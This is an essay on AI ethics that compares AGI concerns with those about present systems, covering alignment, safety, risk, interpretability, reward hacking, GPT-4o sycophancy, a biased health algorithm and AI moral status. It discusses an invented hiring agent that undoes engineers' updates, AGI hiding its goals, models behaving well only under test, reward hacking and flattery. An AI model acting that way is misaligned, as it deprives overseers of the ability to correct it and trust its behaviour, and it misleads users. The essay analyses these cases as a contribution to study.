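Only extinction and human identity belong almost entirely to the AGI debate. Privacy is the clearest example of a worry that belongs mainly to the general AI debate, but this may reflect an oversight in the AGI debate rather than a real difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that existing systems can already infer facts that people want to hide or don't know about themselves. A more capable machine could presumably infer more from less data, so anyone who worries about privacy today has reason to worry about it under AGI too.

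Most of the other topics appear in both debates but raise different questions in each, and an answer to one question may not help with the other. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan and the applicant asks why. The bank could switch to a simpler program, or have an auditor test which facts changed the result. Neither remedy would much help a committee trying to follow the reasoning of a machine far more intelligent than its members. The two problems still overlap, because many present systems are already opaque to the experts who built them.

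Duties to future people differ in a deeper way. In the guidelines, this concern appears mainly under sustainability, for example as a call for AI to use less energy. If today's data centres worsen the climate, people in 2100 will exist and will be worse off for it. If AGI causes extinction, they will never exist. Some philosophers think it is terrible to prevent billions of good lives, while others think that nobody can be wronged by never being born. Someone in the second group could care a great deal about energy use and still reject the argument from future generations for preventing extinction. (They would still have an obvious reason to oppose the killing of everyone now alive.)

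Questions raised about AGI can also come up for existing systems. In Graham's texts, the choice between rules and consequences was about a machine that did not exist. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) reviews 33 philosophy papers on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and finds that values and moral theory are one of eight main themes. One of the papers argues that developers cannot align an agent with "human values" in general, because they must decide which value judgements its behaviour should rest on. People who build agents therefore face a version of the question raised about AGI in Graham's texts, although the review does not show that they got it from the AGI debate.

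### Could a machine discover moral facts?

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, "slavery is wrong" was true even in societies where everybody approved of slavery. Some of Graham's technicians thought AGI might be able to establish such truths. One of them, Dameski, noted that human societies have tended to condemn murder, rape and incest, and took this as a sign that certain moral rules are universal.

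Graham tentatively expected philosophers to find moral facts plausible, because in a survey of the profession 56 per cent favoured moral realism and 28 per cent opposed it. The philosophy texts expressed scepticism about using AGI to look for moral facts. This doesn't contradict his prediction, since a person can believe in moral facts and still distrust a machine's findings about them. According to Worley, if developers built an AGI on the assumption that moral facts exist and were wrong, it would either find no guidance when human values conflict or mistake arbitrary claims for facts. Graham added that it might then force everyone to obey those claims.

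Nobody has this worry about a loan model, which uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the chance that the applicant will repay. Suppose it refuses people from one district twice as often as people elsewhere with the same income. The bank must decide whether this is unfair, because the model cannot consider the question. Lu makes the general point that what people now call AI ethics is really the ethics of those who design and use the systems. It therefore raises few new questions about the nature of morality.

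AGI is different because it could, by definition, do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people can, and moral reasoning is one of them. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if people can answer ethical questions by reasoning and weighing evidence, a superintelligence should be able to answer them better. Lu agrees that if moral facts exist, a superintelligence is much more likely than humans to discover them, but adds that people might be unable to follow its reasoning, and that its goals could be as foreign to them as human morality is to ants. They would have to either trust a conclusion they could not check or reject one that might be right.

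The problem remains even if we give up on moral facts. Moral relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture or a person's outlook. According to Lu, relativism appeals to people largely because they think they might share another culture's judgements if they had grown up there. But nobody can imagine growing up as a superintelligence. Relativism would also offer no way to settle a disagreement between a superintelligence and humanity about whether humans should survive.

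Chatbots fall between the loan model and AGI. People already ask them for moral advice, so problems with that advice matter in practice well before AGI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2023 study that found no significant difference in how highly people valued ethical advice from humans and from AI. The study measured people's opinions of the advice, not whether it was right. Lu reports Klincewicz and Frank's warning that an adviser built to detect moral facts could mistake a common human bias for a moral fact. An adviser built on the view that morality depends on human attitudes would avoid claiming authority about moral facts, but then it is unclear why anyone should consult it.

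Even if AI found deep patterns that many moral systems share, this might not prove moral realism. *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (2025) considers such a discovery and sets out several ways to interpret it. Suppose an AI finds that every known society restricts killing within the group. A realist could say that it has detected a moral fact. Others could say that the pattern reflects shared attitudes, conditions for any reasonable discussion, or what helps societies function. These other explanations also weaken Dameski's argument, because humans may agree about murder only because they evolved under similar pressures, and a machine did not evolve under them.

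*Against Coercion* (2026) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the possibility of moral facts. It argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the correct values whether or not its designers want it to. But knowing what is right may not make a machine care about it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Kantian philosophers tend to disagree because they think better reasoning brings better moral understanding and conduct. *Against Coercion* avoids this dispute only by assuming that the AI is already the right kind of moral agent. Whether that assumption is true is what the AI's designers would most need to know.

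### Whether to build AGI at all

Much of the AGI debate concerns how to make such a machine safe. Klotz (2026) points out in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that this assumes an answer to the earlier question of whether anyone should build it.

Klotz argues that even a well-aligned AGI might create new threats, because general problem-solving ability can always serve dangerous ends. Klotz also argues that general intelligence may be a poor strategy for survival. Horseshoe crabs and their relatives have lasted more than 450 million years without it, while modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years and have already invented several ways to destroy themselves. This comparison is unfair because it sets a whole lineage against a single species, and humans also have ancestors going back 450 million years. The first argument is stronger and doesn't depend on the comparison.

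Klotz proposes that AGI's developers should have to show that the risks are manageable, instead of critics having to show that they are not, but does not conclude that governments should ban AGI. This is reasonable for a risk of extinction, but if AGI would prevent other disasters, as the technicians hope, delaying it could also lead to deaths. Klotz adds that the makers of a conscious AGI would owe it something, much as parents owe something to their children. The makers would have to ask whether it could live well, and not only whether it would be useful or obedient.

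The usual reply is that somebody will build AGI anyway, so it should be people with good intentions. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) calls this an important argument and compares it to the reasoning of American scientists who built the atomic bomb for fear that Nazi Germany would build one first. The argument can fail because the feared rival may be far behind, as Germany never came close to a bomb, and because every group in a race can believe its own intentions are good.

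Narrow systems raise a similar question when people propose to ban a particular use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes campaigns against autonomous weapons and sex robots. Opponents argue that autonomous weapons take responsibility for killing away from humans and could make wars more likely. Supporters answer that robots might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers. According to the encyclopedia, a total ban on these weapons now seems out of reach.

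Banning one use of AI gives up less than banning AGI would. A country that gives up autonomous weapons can still use the same image-recognition software in farm machinery, while a country that gives up AGI loses all of its uses, including medical ones. Mistakes about narrow systems are also usually easier to correct. If a city regrets buying software that predicts crime, it can cancel the contract, though this won't undo the harm to people whom the police wrongly targeted. A mistake about AGI may be impossible to correct. The argument for building AGI before rivals do also applies to weapons, since a government may fear that its enemies will build them. It applies much less to loan software, because a bank that goes without it loses some business at most.

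The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a worldwide moratorium, until at least 2050, on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, because such consciousness could lead to suffering on a huge scale. The moratorium would not ban a particular use of AI or a level of intelligence, and it could apply to a system far less capable than AGI if there were a real chance that the system could suffer.

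## Words the two debates share and use differently

People in both debates say that AI should be aligned, safe and transparent, but they can still want different things from AI because they use these words differently. An argument that depends on one of these words may therefore work in one debate and fail in the other.

### Alignment

The phrase "AI alignment" came into use around 2016 among people who worried about very powerful future machines. The blog post *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes the original aim as a system so well matched to your goals or values that you can safely delegate to it. Other researchers then borrowed the word for chatbots and for social problems. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three resulting senses:

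- Task reliability: a system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want.
- Social judiciousness: a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable social trends.
- Takeover avoidance: a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". The fear is of an AGI that hides its goals until nobody can stop it.

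Engineers in both debates use the first sense. The second is typical of debate about present systems, and the third of debate about AGI. Critics of present systems also tend to judge a program together with the people and institutions around it, while people who fear an AI takeover look at the program's own goals.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the problem into a technical part, how to encode values in a machine so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative part, which values, if any, to encode. Gabriel doubts that the two separate neatly enough for researchers to solve the technical part first and load the values later, as some hope to do. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. This method suits utilitarianism better than it suits rights, which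 forbid certain acts however much good they would do, so the choice of method may limit the choice of values. Developers who let a machine learn from human examples still face the normative part, because they must decide whose examples to use.

Gabriel then considers six things that a machine could align with.

| Target | The machine does what... | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | I tell it to do | It may take me too literally, as when King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold |
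| Expressed intentions | I mean it to do | I may intend something foolish or cruel |
| Revealed preferences | my behaviour suggests I prefer | Addicts choose things that harm them, and people with few opportunities learn to want little |
| Informed preferences | I would want if I were rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to hurt others |
| Interests | is objectively best for me | Stealing may be in my interest |
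| Values | it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | People disagree about morality and about who should decide |

Gabriel favours the last target because moral principles can combine the others, for example by letting people direct a machine as they like unless this would harm someone else. The task is then to find a fair way to choose the principles, which does not require proving which moral theory is true. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise treats preferences as evidence of people's values rather than as the target of alignment.

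Whether a system counts as aligned depends on what it is supposed to be aligned with, as two invented cases show. In the first, a bank wants the most profitable loans, and its scoring model finds them but also turns away reliable people from a poor district, because checking them properly would cost more than their small loans would earn. The bank knows this and doesn't mind. The model is aligned with the bank's instructions, intentions and interests. Whether it is aligned with values depends on whose values, since the banker may see nothing wrong and the wider society may be appalled. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that researchers have mostly studied alignment with a single operator, which leaves out people like the applicants. In the terms of Jha and colleagues, the model succeeds at task reliability and fails at social judiciousness. Their wording for takeover avoidance,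 read literally, might also cover the model, because it pursues profit with bad effects, but nobody fears that a loan model will escape human control.

In the second case, a company uses an AI agent to shortlist job applicants, and every audit finds the shortlists fair. When engineers try to update the agent, it restores its old settings. A critic who looks only at social effects would have no complaint, because the agent has done no known damage. But its developers wanted a system they could correct, and by that standard it is misaligned. Someone worried about AGI would be alarmed, because an agent with a hidden goal would have good reason to produce fair shortlists for now. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that recent definitions count unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment even if no harm follows. It is less clear whether the agent is misaligned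 if the target is values, as Gabriel uses the term. If the update would have made the shortlists unfair, the agent may have prevented an injustice, though few people would want it to make that decision for itself.

Jha and colleagues conclude that no single ideal of alignment can cover all three senses, because the same change can advance one and set back another. For example, training a model to invent fewer facts reduces misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent, which could help a machine with bad goals. This conflict is real, but it doesn't show that "alignment" has several meanings, just as a drug that helps the heart and damages the liver doesn't show that "healthy" means something different for each organ.

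Alignment is better understood as one concept with several applications. It is a relation between a system and a standard that the system ought to meet. Both a loan model and an AGI can be aligned in this sense, and *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) argues that alignment problems arise even for systems with no agency. But "this model is aligned" is incomplete until the speaker names the standard.

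### Safety

Engineers usually call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. In the AGI debate, "AI safety" usually means preventing a catastrophe. The blog post *Alignment and Safety, Part One*, by a founding research director of what was then the UK's AI Safety Institute, explains how the two uses became mixed. People worried about human extinction adopted the term around 2015 and stretched it to cover problems such as self-driving car crashes, partly to make their own concern respectable. This worked well enough that they later promoted "existential safety" to get the narrower meaning back.

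In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a very broad meaning of "AI safety", on which research belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. They accept that many safety researchers don't use the term this way, but argue that those researchers should, because this concept would serve two purposes better than its rivals.

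A definition of the field must first explain why its main projects belong together. A definition based on preventing harm does this, because it covers both research on present systems, such as testing whether attackers can trick a model, and philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power. A definition based on catastrophe would leave out much of the research on present systems, and one based on engineering methods would leave out the philosophical work. Focusing on harm also makes it easier to see links between ordinary and extreme harms. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data.

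The second job is to help reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a field devoted to catastrophe automatically gives other harms low priority, whereas a field devoted to all harms can support whatever work prevents the most harm. Work on catastrophe would still come first if it had the most merit, though they suspect it doesn't.

Their definition therefore covers bias, along with privacy, misinformation and extinction, and they want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. But the definition doesn't cover all of AI ethics, because some ethical questions aren't mainly about preventing harm. These include whether a company has the right to hold so much power, which is a question of legitimacy, and what it owes to people it has already hurt, which is a question of justice.

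One objection is that a word this broad stops being useful. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, show that the meaning of "safety" has spread from physical injury and severe psychological damage to systemic injustice, extinction and lower emotional wellbeing. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, John Tasioulas, who directed an AI ethics institute at Oxford, complained that the concept now included "pretty much all values under the sun". Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, want it to cover harms to people's emotional lives more fully. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the expansion is good overall, but they point out that it may push developers to state which harms they have considered, which would make safety claims easier to check.

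A stronger objection is that Harding and Kirk-Giannini mistake what one field studies for what everyone prioritizes. Cancer researchers don't prioritize malaria, but this doesn't hurt malaria patients if someone else funds malaria research. Specialists also learn what success looks like in their own area, and a merged field could be worse at both kinds of work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can reply that governments use the word "safety", unlike "cancer", to decide which AI experts to consult. This is a good reason to invite more people to safety summits, but a much weaker reason to merge research fields.

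Who controls the definition of safety can matter. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), the American car industry treated safety as a matter of better roads and drivers, not car design, until Ralph Nader attacked this view in 1965. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, sees a similar danger when AI developers treat a system as safe because it does what they intend. A self-driving car may move into the correct lane for a turn, as its makers intend, and still force another driver to brake hard. The bank's loan model also works as intended, but that doesn't show that it is safe.

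"Safe" means "without unacceptable harm" in both debates, but people disagree about which harms count. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) mentions the question of whether air pollution is a car safety issue, and someone who says no may dislike pollution as much as anyone. "AI safety" is also the name of a research community, which may not call a study of a biased loan model safety research even if the model is unsafe.

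### Risk and harm

A risk is the chance of a future loss, usually weighted by how severe the loss would be. Debate about present systems often concerns harm, meaning an injury that identifiable people have already suffered. The same fault can create a risk and later cause harm. If a hospital program will give each of 50,000 patients a 1-in-1,000 chance of missing treatment they need, the expected loss before anyone uses it is 50 missed treatments, but nobody can say whose. A year later, perhaps 47 patients have gone untreated, and each can be identified and may have a claim against the hospital.

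The two call for different evidence. Ratti's *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* describes a real program that judged Black patients to be healthier than equally sick white patients. It used past spending on health care as a sign of need, and people with poor access to care spend less. Researchers could discover the error by comparing its scores with how sick the patients were. To show that it harmed a particular patient, they would also need to know what care that patient would otherwise have received.

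Nobody can collect such records for human extinction. The evidence for that risk consists of forecasts, arguments about how advanced machines would behave, and experiments on weaker systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the experiments support conclusions about future AI only if future systems are similar enough to present ones. The absence of victims is strong evidence against a claim that harm has occurred, but much weaker evidence against a claim of risk. No city has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945, but few people conclude that the risk is zero. Still, anyone who warns of a risk should be able to say what evidence would make them less worried.

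Some critics of the AGI debate contrast "concrete harms" with "speculative risks". Jha and colleagues reply that the difference is one of degree, because claims about how a program affects society also require some speculation. The hospital study's finding about the scores, for example, is concrete, but a claim that such programs will widen health inequality for decades would be a forecast.

Risk and harm are different concepts, and each can have the same meaning in both debates. People confuse them when they demand evidence of past injury for a claim about the future, or treat a large expected loss as if it had already happened.

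Harm also differs from injustice. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant because of her ethnicity, and she then finds a cheaper loan elsewhere. The bank has wronged her even though she may be better off, so someone who counted only harms would miss the injustice.

### Transparency and interpretability

In debate about present AI systems, transparency often means giving the people affected by a decision an explanation they can use. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned £4,000 more a year. She then knows what she could change or challenge, but almost nothing about how the bank's program works. Ratti reports that some philosophers go further and treat explaining a system as a way of justifying it in light of its goals.

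The AGI debate is more concerned with interpretability, understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious version, try to trace the causes of a model's behaviour through its internal calculations. They might find a pattern of activity that appears only during tests, which could help expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. This would not help the loan applicant. The company could also learn this about its model without telling the public.

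Transparency concerns what institutions disclose or owe to people, while interpretability concerns what researchers can find out about a machine. Research on the two is also separate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found most mechanistic methods only in their sample of safety papers, and *Whose Safety?* (2026) classes explaining deployed models separately from interpreting highly capable ones. But interpretability can serve transparency. If researchers found that a loan model inferred applicants' ethnicity from their addresses, a regulator could use that finding to explain a pattern of refusals.

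### Autonomy

"Autonomy" is the clearest example of one word with two meanings. A machine has autonomy if it can pursue a goal for some time without human supervision, while a person has autonomy if they run their own life. Gabriel first uses the word for computer systems that act with less human direction, and later for one of the things that make a human life go well.

A chatbot that only responds to prompts has very little autonomy, but it can still damage a person's autonomy, meaning their control over their own life. Someone might ask it which job to take and whom to date until they no longer trust their own judgement. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention such over-reliance as an "autonomy harm". Conversely, a robot could inspect undersea cables alone for a month without reducing anyone's personal autonomy.

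Giving machines more autonomy can also increase or reduce human autonomy. A self-driving car lets a blind passenger travel without asking for a lift, while a program that rejects job applicants without human review can leave them with nobody to appeal to. Respect for autonomy is a principle about people, so it isn't by itself a reason to let machines act unsupervised, and someone can warn against autonomous machines without rejecting the principle.

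### Criticism aimed at the wrong kind of ethics

Even critics who use a word correctly may fault an author for failing at a job the author never took on. Ratti thinks that several familiar complaints about AI ethics make this mistake, because AI ethics includes three kinds of inquiry. The hospital program raises a question for each:

- "Ethics and AI" compares what a system does, and what people use it for, with moral commitments from outside. Is it fair to give equally sick patients different scores?
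- "Ethics in AI" tries to build such commitments into the system. What should replace spending as the measure of need?
- "Ethics of AI" studies how a system and the setting where people use it shape each other. How does unequal access to care affect the scores, and how do the scores then affect who gets care?

Critics often call ethical principles useless because engineers can't apply them directly. Ratti answers that principles work more like a constitution, guiding a community that then has to weigh them and write detailed rules. The criticism would be justified if someone had offered "be fair" as a design method, but most people who write principles are doing the first kind of ethics. Other critics complain that programmers' tools for measuring fairness rely on unexamined moral assumptions. Ratti suggests that defending those assumptions is also a job for the first kind of ethics, and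 that the people who build the tools need not do it.

The first defence is better than the second. Ratti mentions the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its maker said it was not discriminatory because a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. The news organisation ProPublica said it was discriminatory because Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have received a high score. A programmer who adopts either measure of fairness takes a side in a moral argument, even if she leaves a philosopher to defend it.

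Ratti's distinction also helps with disputes between the two debates. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the charge that warnings about dangerous "misaligned" AI help developers evade accountability. This is a fair criticism of a company that treats alignment as its only responsibility. It doesn't apply to a researcher who is trying to build an agent that accepts updates, because she never claimed to settle who should be accountable for its use. Dismissing the hospital study because it doesn't address superintelligence would be the same mistake in reverse.

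### When shared words help

A shared word is useful when it helps people find work or questions that both debates need. Jha and colleagues give the example of filtering training data, which may help both people worried about bias and people worried about an AI takeover. Gabriel's question of who should choose a machine's values applies to a model that assesses loan applications as well as to AGI, so someone who finds it under "alignment" in one debate has a reason to look for answers in the other.

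People who accept the same sentence only appear to agree if each of them fills in its missing details differently. The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent", but according to Jha and colleagues, the Act's discussion of audits doesn't separate the senses of alignment. An official worried about discrimination could therefore order an alignment audit and receive a test of whether the model can copy itself. If the model passed, the official might wrongly conclude that it doesn't discriminate.

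*AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds a similar problem with "control", which can mean steering AI systems in general or a specific set of guardrails for AGI, and recommends a standard vocabulary. Shared definitions would make orders and contracts clearer, but they wouldn't settle which kind of control should be funded.

People can also check for false agreement without waiting for a standard, by asking each other what result would make a system fail. Two managers who agree to an alignment audit of the job-shortlisting agent may find that they need two tests, because one would fail the agent for producing unfair shortlists and the other for undoing an update.

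## What thinking about AGI has given to the ethics of present systems

Imaginary machines may help people understand real ones in the way that frictionless surfaces help physics students understand motion. Every real surface has some friction, but a student who imagines one without it can see that a moving cart needs no push to keep going. She can then allow for friction when she studies a real cart. The matching argument about AI has three premises and a conclusion:

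- An imagined AGI shows some feature of AI in a pure form, without the complications of real systems.
- Present systems have that feature to some degree.
- The feature works in much the same way at that lower degree.
- Therefore, analysing the imagined AGI helps to explain present systems.

The argument doesn't depend on when, or whether, AGI arrives. But it can fail if it leaves out something that matters in present systems, just as someone who knows only how objects fall in a vacuum will be badly wrong about a feather. Even a sound argument may be unnecessary if people who study present systems could have learned the same thing more directly. Misspecified objectives and moral status are good tests of the argument, since people worried about both in imagined machines and now discuss both in connection with real products.

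### From forced smiles to flattery

An objective is misspecified when it differs from what the designers wanted. Bostrom called one result "perverse instantiation", in which an AI meets its goal as written but violates its designers' intentions. An AI told to make us smile, for example, could paralyse our faces into smiles. In an article for the IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, the philosopher John Danaher recounts how Bostrom tried to repair the instruction. If the designers forbid direct interference with facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it can put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

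According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 12*, Bostrom says such a clever machine would know that nobody meant this but wouldn't care, because its goal is to make us smile, not to do what we meant. When an ordinary program does harm, the cause may be poor data, a coding error or a lack of intelligence. Bostrom's machine has none of these faults, so the harm can only come from its goal.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, applied the idea to a robot that cleans offices. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes. If they reward it for using up cleaning supplies, which normally run down as offices are cleaned, it may pour bleach down the drain. The researchers called this "reward hacking". They noted that public discussion had focused on misspecified objectives in superintelligent agents, but thought it unnecessary to invoke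 such extreme scenarios, which could encourage imprecise speculation. They also acknowledged that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies very advanced AI, had worked on a few of the same problems.

This is fairly good evidence that ideas passed from the AGI debate into research on ordinary machine learning. But Amodei and colleagues also drew on other sources. One was Goodhart's law, a principle from economics that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Other examples came from earlier work on software, such as a program that shows popular advertisements in larger type and so makes them even more popular.

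Real systems do earn rewards without doing what their designers intended. DeepMind (2020) described a program that was supposed to race a boat in a computer game but instead circled the marina collecting points. In another case, the designers wanted a system to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded it for getting the red block's bottom face high off the floor. It could earn the reward by flipping the block over.

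A 2016 passage by Amodei and colleagues comes close to predicting a problem with chatbots. Ideally, they wrote, a cleaning robot's reward would depend on how happy users would be after inspecting its work for a few hours. That would take too long, so designers might check only whether users seem happy when they see the office, and a robot could pass that check by hiding the mess under the rug.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. The company trains a model by scoring its answers on several signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal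 based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

The idea of a misspecified objective explains this case well. The company wanted answers that helped people but partly rewarded answers that pleased them. Making the model more capable would not have fixed this, because it could then have flattered people more skilfully.

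Bostrom's thought experiment explains the decision to release the update less well. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company went ahead. This could be called a second misspecified objective, since managers also treated approval as a sign of benefit, but they had a warning and chose to overrule it. The thought experiment offers no guidance on how much weight a company should give an uneasy employee when test results look good.

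People knew without a theory of AGI that those who depend on approval, such as royal courtiers, learn to flatter. The theory contributed the idea of looking for the same fault in software that has no wish to be liked.

### The health algorithm

Ratti's example of the hospital program that underrated Black patients' needs matches a 2019 study in *Science* by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Companies and hospitals applied programs of this type to roughly 200 million people a year.

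The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. The program gave each patient a risk score. Patients in the top 3 per cent qualified for extra care automatically, and the program referred others in the top 45 per cent to their doctors for consideration. At the 3 per cent cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those above the cut-off. When the researchers simulated a program that treated equally sick people equally, that share rose to 46.5 per cent.

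The program did not use race as an input, and it was good at the task its makers had set, which was to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so by this standard the program was roughly fair. But it treated lower spending as a sign of better health, and among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudice.

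The researchers then trained three new programs on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each program put in the top 3 per cent.

| What the program predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
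| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three programs found expensive and sick patients reasonably well, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first and the last. Anyone who checked only overall accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

The idea of a misspecified objective explains why an accurate program that never saw patients' race could still do harm. Amodei and colleagues had warned in 2016 that such an objective can lead to harmful results even with perfect learning and infinite data. Predicting cost more accurately would not have corrected the mistake. The idea also points to the remedy, which is to predict something other than cost.

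Describing the problem as bias identifies who lost care and the unequal treatment that made cost a poor measure of their needs, which the idea of a misspecified objective leaves out. It also explains why the result was unjust as well as inefficient. If cost had understated everyone's needs equally, the program would have ranked patients correctly and the choice of objective would have done little damage. Calling the objective "misspecified" also means assuming that we know what the designers wanted. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the extra care was partly meant to save money, which made predicting cost a reasonable choice. If a hospital cared only about savings, the objective could be unfair without being misspecified, as with the bank's loan model.

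The researchers found this without any theory of AGI. None of the main paper's 45 references, as reprinted in a Data, Responsibly course reader, is a work on AGI or AI safety. They called the fault "label choice bias" and connected it to research on how data scientists turn a vague aim into something they can measure. Obermeyer still arrived at a diagnosis much like Bostrom's. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, he said that people get angry at algorithms that are only doing what we tell them. That idea could have prompted someone to ask whether cost was the right target, but only patient records could show that it was the wrong one and for which patients.

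The comparison with Bostrom's machine could even mislead people about the remedy. His machine searches for another way to produce smiles each time its designers repair its instruction, but the health program did not search for loopholes. After the program's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, it worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. According to the reprint by Data, Responsibly, this reduced the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores from 48,772 to 7,758, a fall of 84 per cent. An ethicist who had learned from Bostrom that such repairs always fail might have given up on a program that was largely fixable. A chatbot in training falls between the two cases, because it does not plot against its designers, but training can reward any form of flattery their tests miss.

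### Moral status

A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. Consciousness was already a theme in the AGI texts that Graham collected, mostly as a question about machines nobody had built. Thought experiments suit this question because a philosopher can stipulate that a machine feels pain and then ask what people would owe it.

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or strongly agentic in the near future, and that companies should start preparing. Their reference list shows that writing about hypothetical minds helped to start a debate about systems that people use. It includes philosophical works such as *Artificial You*, on AI and the future of the mind, and an essay on designing AI with rights and self-respect. It also includes technical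 research on existing language models.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. The company said it was highly uncertain whether the models had moral status, but wanted to take simple precautions in case they did.

The argument from imagined machines is weaker for machine suffering than for objectives. Researchers can watch a program collect points instead of finishing a race, but nobody knows whether present models have any consciousness. If they have none, an analysis of what we would owe a suffering machine doesn't apply to them. Asking a chatbot is little help, because it learned to write from conscious people and might describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any. Long, Sebo and colleagues avoid this problem by arguing about how to act when AI consciousness is possible but uncertain, so their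 conclusion doesn't require that any present model can suffer.

Thinking about advanced AI can still make the question clearer. Seth Lazar's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that software agents could copy, divide and merge themselves, while our moral theories assume persons who are roughly equal and depend on one another. Part of this problem already exists. A popular chatbot holds many conversations at once, so anyone who wants to protect it from abuse has to say what they are protecting. If it is the model, ending one conversation may achieve little while thousands of similar ones continue. If each conversation has its own subject, ending it might be closer to killing than to rescue. People who thought only about human victims would probably not have noticed this difficulty.

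Pope Leo XIV objected in October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. The objection is strong against legal personhood, because a bank whose loan program was a legal person could tell rejected applicants to sue the program, which has no money. It is weaker against asking whether a model can suffer, because a dog's pain matters morally and its owner is still responsible if it bites a child.

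Attention to machines can also obscure what companies owe to people. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a 2020 workshop paper that they posted online in 2024, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe describe poorly paid workers who label large amounts of data for AI systems, some of it graphic. They cite an article by Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk called "Robot rights? Let's talk about human welfare instead". A company could look after both its workers and its models, but only the workers' suffering is certain. A company that protects its chatbot from abusive messages should have to explain what it does for the people whose job is to read such messages.

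### Systems that don't work

Raji and Dobbe complained more broadly that theories about AI accidents describe an idealised machine and its designer, while real accidents usually involve many people and institutions. They compared three of the problems on the 2016 list with real cases.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. This resembles what researchers call absent supervision. Uber's managers already had the obvious remedy, since they could review what drivers were doing, but they rarely did so. American accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Two years earlier, a Tesla driver had died in Florida when neither he nor the car's Autopilot braked for a truck. Researchers on advanced AI had worked on ensuring that people can interrupt a machine. The Tesla driver could interrupt Autopilot, but he relied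 on it too much and wasn't ready to step in.

A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million on an IBM Watson system meant to advise doctors. Because of privacy laws, the system learned from official guidelines and journals instead of patients' records. Its advice was often too general, and the centre closed the project before any doctor trusted it enough to use it on patients.

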